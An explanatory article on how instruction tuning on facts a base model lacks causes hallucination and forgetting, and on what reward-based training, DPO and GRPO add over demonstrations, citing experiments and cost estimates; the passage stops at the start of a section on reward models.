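Instruction tuning can make a model less truthful even if every demonstration is true. A true answer may contain facts that the base model did not learn in pretraining. Training on that answer can teach the model to state things it has no basis for, and can also impair its recall of facts it did learn. Experiments since 2024 have found both effects. Developers can avoid much of the harm by matching the demonstrations to what the base model learned in pretraining.

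### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, gave the best-known version of the argument in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023. Berkeley News released the talk as a podcast episode, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. Schulman compared a base model to a graph of linked facts, and instruction tuning to learning to turn that graph into answers.

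The Decoder reported two of his examples. In the first, a demonstration asks for the genre of Star Wars and answers "Sci-Fi". If the base model already has this fact, it learns to answer from its graph. In the second, a demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answers "Solo". If the film wasn't in the base model's training data, the answer isn't in its graph, so the model learns to produce a plausible title instead.

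The opposite mistake is to demonstrate "I don't know" when the model does know the answer, which teaches it to withhold information. Even careful writers can make either mistake, because they can't see what the model knows.

Leo Gao had made a similar argument two years earlier, in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Let $h$ be information that the writer had and the model lacks. The closest the model can come to imitating the writer's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

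$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\, P(h \mid x)$$

Picking an answer from this distribution means guessing $h$ and then answering as if the guess were certain. For example, a model might give "Solo" a 30% chance of being the right title and split the rest among other titles. The demonstrations all state their titles confidently, so a model that imitates them well picks one of its guesses and states it just as confidently. If it picks "Solo", it has a 70% chance of being wrong, and readers can't tell from the wording that it guessed.

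Schulman's remedy combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning. Demonstrations can show a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error, and reinforcement learning can then teach it when to do so. Because the reward applies to the model's own answers, the judge only has to check whether an answer is right, without working out what the model has learned. A model that guesses will often be wrong and lose reward.

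This works only if the reward makes a wrong answer worse than no answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave a model 2 points for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$ on average, so the model should decline whenever $p$ is below 0.6. When they also set the reward for declining to −3, guessing was never worse than declining. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the first reward mostly declined, while the one trained with the second mostly guessed.

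Schulman acknowledged that OpenAI's reward model fell short of this because it predicted which of two answers people would prefer, not how much more correct one was.

### Which requests the argument covers

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg developed the argument that same month in a note, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), which separates requests by where the content of the answer should come from.

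The argument doesn't apply to requests that supply a text to summarise, translate or search. The text gives the writer and the model the same facts, so imitation works well if the demonstrated answer stays within the text. The argument also doesn't apply to creative requests, where the user wants invention, although writing a haiku, for example, still requires knowledge of the form.

It does apply to requests for knowledge, such as "What are common causes of flu". If the model has the knowledge to answer, the demonstration teaches it to use that knowledge. If it doesn't, Goldberg thinks the model may memorise that one answer, which he considers harmless but of little use, or it may learn to answer such questions anyway, which amounts to making things up. He adds that copying a stronger model's answers has the same problem, since the two models have different knowledge. The copy may learn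 to make up answers to questions that only the stronger model could answer, and to decline questions that it could have answered but the stronger model couldn't.

One reader objected that InstructGPT's supervised model made things up less often than the RLHF model, but that comparison covered only tasks with a source text, and Goldberg's argument doesn't imply that RLHF would do better on those. A stronger objection is that instruction tuning usually changes all of a model's parameters, so it might add the missing fact, as pretraining would.

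### What happens when a model learns unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short questions with answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and first measured which answers the base model knew. They asked each question with ten random sets of four solved examples in front of it, each time recording the model's most probable answer and 16 answers that it picked partly at random. They used these 170 answers to place the question in one of four categories.

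| Category | Base model's answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Right only among the random picks | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

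The researchers then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy.

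With longer training, they did real harm. After 50 passes the model could reproduce every training answer, but its accuracy on new questions had fallen, and it fell further the more unknown facts the set contained. When the researchers removed the unknown examples, long training cost very little. A linear equation describes the pattern well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

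Accuracy is in per cent, $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment with such a set, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%.

Long training on a set made up entirely of unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling facts it had known firmly, with accuracy on highly known questions falling from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that the training set did not contain. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis, much as Schulman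 had suggested.

Instruction tuning can teach a model new facts, but slowly, and learning them makes the model less accurate about other facts. Memorising an answer the model didn't already know therefore does more harm than Goldberg assumed.

### Forgetting, and two ways to reduce it

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, interpret the lost accuracy as forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on held-out highly known facts. Accuracy rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained the model only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were 11 to 12 points less accurate when trained with the unknown facts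 than without them.

Less secure knowledge suffered more. On facts in the "maybe known" category, the small model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%.

One remedy is to prevent the model from learning new facts. Language models of this type have attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many facts. Kaplan and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers and trained only the attention layers. The model still learned the question format, but it learned almost none of the new facts and kept nearly all of the old ones.

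The other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts while limiting changes to its other predictions. The researchers first trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a frozen copy. They then trained on the full set with the loss

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for imitating the answers, and $L_{\text{distill}}$ measures the KL divergence between the frozen copy's next-token probabilities and the current model's. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. The distillation term resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, but it is computed on the training answers rather than on answers the model generates.

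| Training method | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All layers, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All layers, known facts only | none in the set | 95.8% |

Methods that limited how much the parameters changed, rather than how much the predictions changed, helped much less and left accuracy between 80% and 84%. Freezing was less dependable in the larger models, where training all the attention layers still caused forgetting and the researchers had to train only a single component of those layers. Self-distillation worked at both sizes.

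They repeated the comparison on 15,000 of Alpaca's machine-written demonstrations. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary training, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with training only the attention layers. All three methods made the answers better than the base model's. A judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's reference answers 50.5% of the time after ordinary training, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training.

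The Alpaca result is weaker than it looks. The test had 229 questions, so 7.4 points is about 17 questions. The peak came partway through ordinary training, and the final model was only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below its starting score. Ordinary instruction data may therefore cause much less forgetting than sets in which half the facts are unknown to the model.

### A habit of guessing, or interference between facts?

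Kaplan and colleagues also tested why the model forgets. They reasoned that if it were learning a general habit of answering without knowledge, any unknown facts should do similar damage. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place was in, and the model learned all the new answers in both cases.

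Training on a million facts about name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. With 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried names with one or two pieces replaced by random ones. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points for the fully name-like places, 7.2 and 3.8 for the partly random names, and 2.1 for the identifiers. The drop was larger when the base model's internal representations of the names were more similar to those of real cities.

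They explain this with a simplified model of memory in which each place has a vector $k$ and each country a vector $u$. One training step on a new place with country $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place by

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\bar{u}$ is the average of the country vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's prediction for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. Learning the same fact about a random identifier affects Milan less. The equation predicts which facts are most at risk, but not how many the model will lose.

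This is good evidence that interference, rather than a general habit of guessing, causes most of the forgetting in this setting. But it doesn't refute Schulman, because Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before training, and Schulman's example was a film the model had never known about. A model could become much more willing to invent film titles without forgetting any facts, and this experiment would not detect the change. The model may also have learned to guess about strange identifiers without carrying that habit over to real cities.

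Kang and colleagues sorted trivia questions by how often Llama 2 7B answered them correctly before fine-tuning, treating those it answered correctly least often as the most unfamiliar. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions, and it declined about equally often whether or not a test question was familiar.

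They suggest that a model has trouble learning the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, so it reduces its loss by learning what such answers usually look like. A multiple-choice test supported this. When the model was trained on unfamiliar questions whose answers were always B or C, its answers to other unfamiliar questions shifted towards B and C. These results directly support Schulman's claim, at least for short answers.

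How far errors spread also depends on wording. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on facts about invented people. Learning unknown facts in one reasoning task lowered accuracy by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. The models' attention to the person's name also fell, and they relied more on the surrounding words. This may help explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw errors spread to unrelated subjects, since short factual questions often share much of their wording.

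### Choosing the answers for a small set

A developer can mostly avoid this problem when teaching politeness or format by using tasks that require few facts from memory, such as rewriting a blunt email, summarising a supplied article or reassuring a nervous speaker. Factual questions need more care, because even a correct, well-written answer may include facts the base model didn't learn in pretraining.

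Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured how common this is in 3,468 English demonstrations from OpenAssistant. They used a stronger model to split each answer into separate claims and write five questions about each factual claim. Qwen3 4B, the base model they planned to train, answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two of its questions produced a supporting answer and at most two produced a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

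The stronger model then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained. The researchers compared models trained on the original and rewritten sets by asking them for biographies of 500 people.

| Training set | Claims supported by the evidence | Supported claims, total | Refusals, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
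| Rewritten answers | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Training on the rewritten set made the model more accurate when it answered, but the model refused half the requests and gave about half as many supported claims in total. On a second test with a wider range of subjects, the share of claims that were supported rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, and the model refused 55 of 500 requests. Simpler filters lost less information but removed fewer errors. FLAME, which trains on the base model's own answers, didn't improve accuracy in this comparison.

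A further experiment kept the number of answers and refusals in the training set fixed, with 302 refusals, and varied only the factual claims in the answers. When all of those claims were already known to the model, 51.8% of the claims in its biographies were supported. This fell to 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were, so removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. The three resulting models refused 214, 13 and 4 of the requested biographies, respectively. Examples of refusing seem to work only if the training answers are limited to known claims.

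The check can keep some facts the model is unsure of. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, training only on highly known facts gave 40.5% accuracy, while training only on "maybe known" facts gave 43.6%. The maybe-known facts helped the model use its less secure knowledge and hardly affected the rest. Li, Fu and colleagues (*Gradual Learning*, 2024) went further by training on such facts, retesting the model, and adding facts that had moved into the category. They mixed in some highly known facts to limit forgetting.

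A developer has to repeat the check for each new base model, because a set that suits one model may contain many facts that another doesn't know. If some unknown facts remain, stopping training early helps, because models learn those facts last. Dang and colleagues found that finishing training with known examples also helps, even when those examples made up only 5% of the data. A developer who needs the model to learn new facts could use self-distillation, continue pretraining on relevant text, or let the model look the facts up.

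The training examples answered with "I don't know" should be questions that the base model repeatedly gets wrong, and the set should also include similar questions that it can answer. If the model is only trained to decline questions about obscure people, it may learn to decline questions about people in general. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which the model didn't know half the answers and replaced all of those answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all the test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

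Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user. Tests of the tradeoff should also include non-factual requests that the model ought to fulfil. Becker and colleagues' model refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those asked for creative writing, where it had no facts to get wrong.

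## What does a reward add that more examples do not?

A demonstration gives a model one more answer to imitate. A reward scores answers the model writes itself, so training can make its better answers more common and its typical mistakes rarer. A reward helps most when good answers are easier to recognise than to write and the model already writes some of them. It may add almost nothing once excellent demonstrations have taught the task.

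### A puzzle about reward models

Developers can use a set of human comparisons in two ways. Offline training adjusts the policy directly to fit the comparisons. Online training, which includes RLHF, first fits a reward model to them and then uses that model to score new answers from the policy.

Online training usually gives better results in practice, even though it looks wasteful. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model can lose some of the information in the comparisons but can't add any. New answers from the policy don't add human judgements either, because the reward model scores them. The researchers also proved that the two routes lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same preferences and training finds the true optimum.

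They reproduced this advantage in a controlled experiment that trained Pythia, a family of open models, to summarise Reddit posts. The online and offline versions started with the same supervised model and the same human comparisons. Both used direct preference optimisation (DPO), an algorithm that makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the results and favoured the online version. Online training even improved a policy that had already been trained offline on the same comparisons.

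One possible explanation is that new answers are valuable in themselves, because they show what the policy currently gets wrong. But their labels come from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons, so they contain no new human judgement. Offline training may also contribute to the gap by keeping the policy less close to its reference model. But earlier studies found that adding a KL penalty to DPO didn't fully close it, and both versions in this experiment used the same form of penalty.

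Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts in the online stage, and the results barely changed. This suggests that the extra answers don't help by making the optimum easier to find when the original data already determine it, since adding more should then help further. The advantage also remained when every summary in the comparisons came from the same starting model, so it may not depend on reward models benefiting from a wider range of data than policies can use.

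A separate reward model generalised better than the reward implied by a DPO policy. It was better at picking the best of many new summaries and more accurate on held-out comparisons. Both had learned from the same data and the same starting model, so the difference still needs an explanation.

### When judging is easier than writing

The explanation that held up best in the tests is the generation–verification gap, which means that judging an answer is often simpler to learn than producing one. Swamy and colleagues illustrate it with a maze, where checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing which way to turn at every point.

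A reward model can narrow the search for a good policy, even though it adds no information beyond the comparisons it was trained on. If people's preferences follow a simple rule, the reward model can learn that rule from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that does well by it. Offline training has to search a much larger set of policies, including many that fit the comparisons without following any simple rule.

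Two results on ordinary summaries fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. The advantage of online training also stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the number of comparisons varied. That advantage should disappear with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then fully determine what the policy should do.

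If this account is right, the advantage should also vanish when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, Swamy and colleagues cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler. Online training then raised the win rate by only about one point. This is fairly weak evidence, since summaries that short may leave little room for improvement.

Second, they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A reward model could predict this score only if it had learned the reference summary for every post, and a model that had learned the summary could generate it directly. Online training didn't improve the score, but more offline training still raised it slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

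These experiments covered only summarisation, but they suggest how politeness and factuality might differ. The gap between judging and writing is probably wide for politeness, because readers can notice a dismissive phrase without being able to write a better one. For factuality, the gap depends on whether the judge has a document to consult, since checking a claim against a document is easier than recalling it from memory. Without a document, a reward model has to rely on what it learned in training, which is close to the ROUGE-L case.

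### What the reward does to the policy

The KL-penalised objective used in RLHF has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take it as their starting point. For a single prompt $x$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. Because $r$ equals $\beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

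$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}$$

The values in the denominator don't generally add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing each by their total, $Z(x)$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

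The optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/$\beta$) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a better answer with probability 0.1 and reward 2, and a worse one with probability 0.9 and reward 0. At a $\beta$ of 1, the better answer's weight is 0.1 × e², or about 0.74, while the other's stays at 0.9. After rescaling, the better answer has a probability of about 0.45. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, its weight is 0.1 × e⁴, or about 5.46, and its probability rises to 0.86. A weaker penalty therefore lets the same reward change the policy much more. The optimum also raises the probability of an answer that the reward model scores too highly, which is how overoptimisation begins.

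The starting probability matters just as much. If the reference model never gives a particular answer, no reward can raise that answer's probability above zero. If it gives the answer once in a million attempts, a reward of 2 at a $\beta$ of 0.5 raises the rate to only about 55 in a million, assuming all other answers have a reward of 0.

Training with a reward also has to find good answers by sampling them. If the model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a good answer with a probability of 0.1 has an 81% chance of appearing at least once. If its probability is 0.001, the chance is only 1.6%, so most batches contain no good answer to reinforce. The first stage of training must therefore make good answers likely enough to appear. A small set of demonstrations is often enough to do this for format.

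The formula treats each answer separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so rewarding good answers to easy prompts can also make good answers to harder ones more likely. This may be how reinforcement learning gradually builds skills that the starting model rarely showed.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO uses the same formula to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

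$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for answers that are more probable under the policy than under the reference model.

The next step is to connect rewards to comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. This is what makes the method practical, since computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up every possible answer. Let $d_w$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer above its value under the reference model, and $d_l$ the same amount for the rejected answer. The loss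 is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the comparisons. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the predicted chance that people prefer $y_w$ is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the value of $\beta\,(d_w - d_l)$ is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14. The predicted preference rises to 53% and the loss falls to 0.63. Predicting a 90% preference requires a difference in log-probability of about 22, but across two 100-token answers that is a change of only 0.11 per token.

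DPO makes larger updates for pairs in which the policy currently ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

It is also simpler to run, because the model doesn't have to generate answers during training. But it learns only from the pairs in the dataset, so it can't detect when the policy starts making a new kind of mistake. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, it can fall even if the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, scoring new answers with a separate reward model improved on this basic version.

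### Experiments that separate the two stages

Four recent studies compare training on demonstrations with training on a reward. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) used the same 100,000 demonstrations for both. Supervised training taught the model to imitate the reference answers. In reward training, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt and received a higher reward for those closer in meaning to the reference, as measured by a separate embedding model, which turns texts into vectors.

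In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow requests with explicit rules, such as a word limit or a banned word. One version learned from a reward, for which another model turned each request into a checklist and a judge model marked the answer on every item. The supervised version imitated answers from the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

The other two studies used tasks whose answers a program can check. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, trained the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to diagnose faults in AI training jobs from their settings and logs.

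| Study | Reward | Demonstrations only | Reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Similarity to a reference answer | 21.0% | 26.3% | 30.7% |
| Dash and colleagues | Checklist marked by a model | 81.9% | 84.2% | not tested |
| Misra and colleagues | Correct final answer | 43.6% | 35.0% | 60.7% |
| Sagtani and Garg | Score from a program | 82.8% | 32.5% | 83.0% |

Each row uses a different test, so the scores are comparable only within a row. The first row shows win rates for Qwen 7B on AlpacaEval, the only test here that covers open-ended requests. The second shows scores on IFEval, where the starting model, already instruction-tuned, scored 73.9%. In the third, a problem counts as solved if either of two attempts is right. The last shows the share of available points on the harder test set. A program can check the results in every row except the first, although Dash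 and colleagues didn't use that program to train their main models.

### Getting more from the same answers

The RLSR result is the most direct answer to this section's question because both methods used the same examples. A likely reason for the gain is that the reward gives credit for any wording with a similar meaning, while imitation favours the writer's exact words. The generation–verification gap can't fully explain the gain, since the judge was given the reference answer and didn't have to learn what a good answer was. The reward version also benefited from knowledge the embedding model had gained in its own training, and it needed more computation.

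The results on other tests were mixed. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, Qwen 7B scored 56.4% before training. Imitating one of the two datasets lowered this to 48.9%, while the reward version scored 53.8% or 57.9%, depending on the embedding model. This fits the argument that imitation can teach a model to state things it doesn't know, although the study didn't test that cause. Both methods improved Llama 8B's score. On a programming test, imitation improved Qwen 7B's score more than the reward did.

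Dash and colleagues also found that imitation lowered Command R7B's score on MATH500, a mathematics test unrelated to the training, from 87.6% to 83.6%, while training with a reward raised it to 89.6%. Imitation trains the model to match every part of an example, including parts unrelated to the skill being taught, whereas a reward puts no direct pressure on features that don't affect it.

The reward helped only when the judge could tell good answers from bad ones well enough, even though a task may be easier to judge than to perform. The reward result in the table used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. When the starting model judged the answers instead, the score after 200 training steps was 73.8%, essentially unchanged.

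### When a reward does most of the work, and when it does almost none

Misra and colleagues inserted realistic errors into the worked solutions used as demonstrations, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each error through to the final answer. In other versions, they changed only the working or only the final answer. When every demonstration contained an error, the supervised model's average score fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to about 60%, almost the same as it reached after correct demonstrations.

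They then used only eight incorrect demonstrations, each three lines long. One included the equation 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning on the full set of GSM8K problems, the model scored 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after correct GSM8K demonstrations and 35.0% with no demonstrations. Across 361 versions of the GSM8K demonstrations, accuracy before reinforcement learning barely correlated with accuracy afterwards. The researchers conclude that the model learns the form of an answer in the supervised stage and the reasoning through reinforcement learning.

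That conclusion is plausible but may be too simple. The test accepted answers only in an exact format, so some of the failures without demonstrations may have been formatting errors. Eight correct demonstrations led to a score of only 60.9%, well below the score with eight wrong ones, which suggests that results vary considerably between small sets. The base model could also solve 22% of the problems before any training, so the reward had some correct reasoning to reinforce.

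Sagtani and Garg found almost the opposite. Training on 1,200 demonstrations raised the score on the harder test set from 30.9% to 82.8%. Adding reinforcement learning raised it by another 0.22 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51), so the gain could be zero. On a separate set with unfamiliar wording and variants of the tasks, it added 0.33 points (interval 0.02 to 0.68). Reinforcement learning without demonstrations improved the base model by only 1.6 points on the harder set.

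The likely reason is the algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Misra and colleagues also used. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Answers above the average become more probable, and answers below it become less probable. If all eight answers score 0.5, the model learns nothing from them because none differs from the average. After the supervised stage, Sagtani and Garg's model often repeated the same mistake. On 95 of the 160 harder tasks it hadn't mastered, its three test answers all received the same score.

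This also helps explain why the two studies' results differ. The mathematics model sometimes solved a problem and sometimes failed, so the reward had successes to reinforce. The fault-diagnosis model rarely produced the better answers it needed to learn. It had also been trained on perfect demonstrations, because the program that generated the tasks supplied the answers. Finally, its reinforcement learning used only 7,680 sampled answers, compared with roughly 320,000 in the mathematics study. A longer run might have improved the model more.

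Before adding a reward stage, a developer can sample several answers to each prompt from the tuned model. If some are clearly better than others, training with a reward can make the better ones more likely. If they all share the same fault, writing a few demonstrations of the missing behaviour is probably a better use of effort.

### How to divide a fixed budget

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, trained more than 1,000 models to find the best split between demonstrations and comparisons. They used budgets of up to 20,000 examples on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, and trained on the comparisons mainly with DPO. With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, the best split usually included a larger share of comparisons, often about three for each demonstration. On three of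 the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations.

Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often gave answers without showing its working, and DPO penalises large departures from the base model's behaviour. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations largely solved the problem and improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%.

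One example problem asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs $5 more than two pairs of heels combined, one at $33 and the other at twice that price. A model trained on 1,000 demonstrations set out the steps neatly but answered $94 because it subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. A model trained only on 10,000 comparisons kept repeating a meaningless line. A model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons gave the correct answer, $104. In mathematics overall, however, even the best split between demonstrations and comparisons was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

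Later work suggests that the exact split matters less than this might imply. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that, on most tasks, splits covering 55% to 75% of the possible range scored within 10% of the best. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each added example helps less than the last, so a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in the amount of data. A 10% tolerance is also generous, since it counts 72% accuracy as close to a best score of 80%.

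Wang and colleagues suggest using a small model to choose the split. The developer trains the smallest model in the same family with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the budget used for demonstrations, finds which splits come within 5% or 10% of the best, and takes the midpoint of that range. In their tests, this split was good enough for a larger model in 94.3% of cases at the 5% tolerance and 97.1% at the 10% tolerance. The main findings held for both DPO and GRPO on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The analysis left out budgets below 5,000 examples, where results were erratic, and tested each model only on the kind of task it was trained on.

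The choice between demonstrations and comparisons also depends on their prices. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison. If demonstrations cost $0.75 each, a developer who spends a quarter of a $5,000 budget on them and the rest on comparisons can buy about 1,670 demonstrations and 5,600 comparisons. With only $500, the developer could afford fewer than 1,000 examples of either kind and should probably buy only demonstrations, about 670 of them.

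Machine-written data are far cheaper. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison when they used GPT-4o, so the larger dataset would cost about $10. But the developer would then be teaching the model GPT-4o's preferences and mistakes.

Neither budget study measured politeness or factuality. For politeness, $0.67 per comparison may be a reasonable price, since a reader can quickly compare the tone of two short replies. Factual comparisons cost more if the judge has to look up the claims. At $20 an hour, ten minutes of checking costs $3.33, so the $3,750 set aside for comparisons would buy about 1,125 instead of 5,600. Without the checks, the comparisons would mostly record which answer sounded more convincing.

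## How does a reward model learn a property that is hard to write down?

A reward model can learn to score tact or care without anyone defining either word. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the model's scores until they predict which answers people choose. The method's main weakness is that other features may predict the same choices. For example, if the more careful answer is usually the longer one, the reward model may learn to score length instead.

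Suppose a company turns down a job applicant. One reply reads "We hired someone else." Another reads "Thank you for coming in on Thursday. We chose someone with more laboratory experience." Most readers would find the second more tactful but would struggle to turn that judgement into a rule. Thanking people is usually polite, yet it would be strange to thank someone for the news of a death. Giving a reason helps here but could hurt if the reason were personal. Care is just as hard to define, since a caveat that improves medical advice may be a distraction in a recipe.

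A judge can compare two replies without a written rule for what makes a reply good. Both replies go to the same person in the same situation, so the judge only has to notice which one works better. That is easier than writing the ideal reply. Lambert writes that RLHF emerged mainly to solve problems like this, because people often can't put their preferences into words.

### From comparisons to scores

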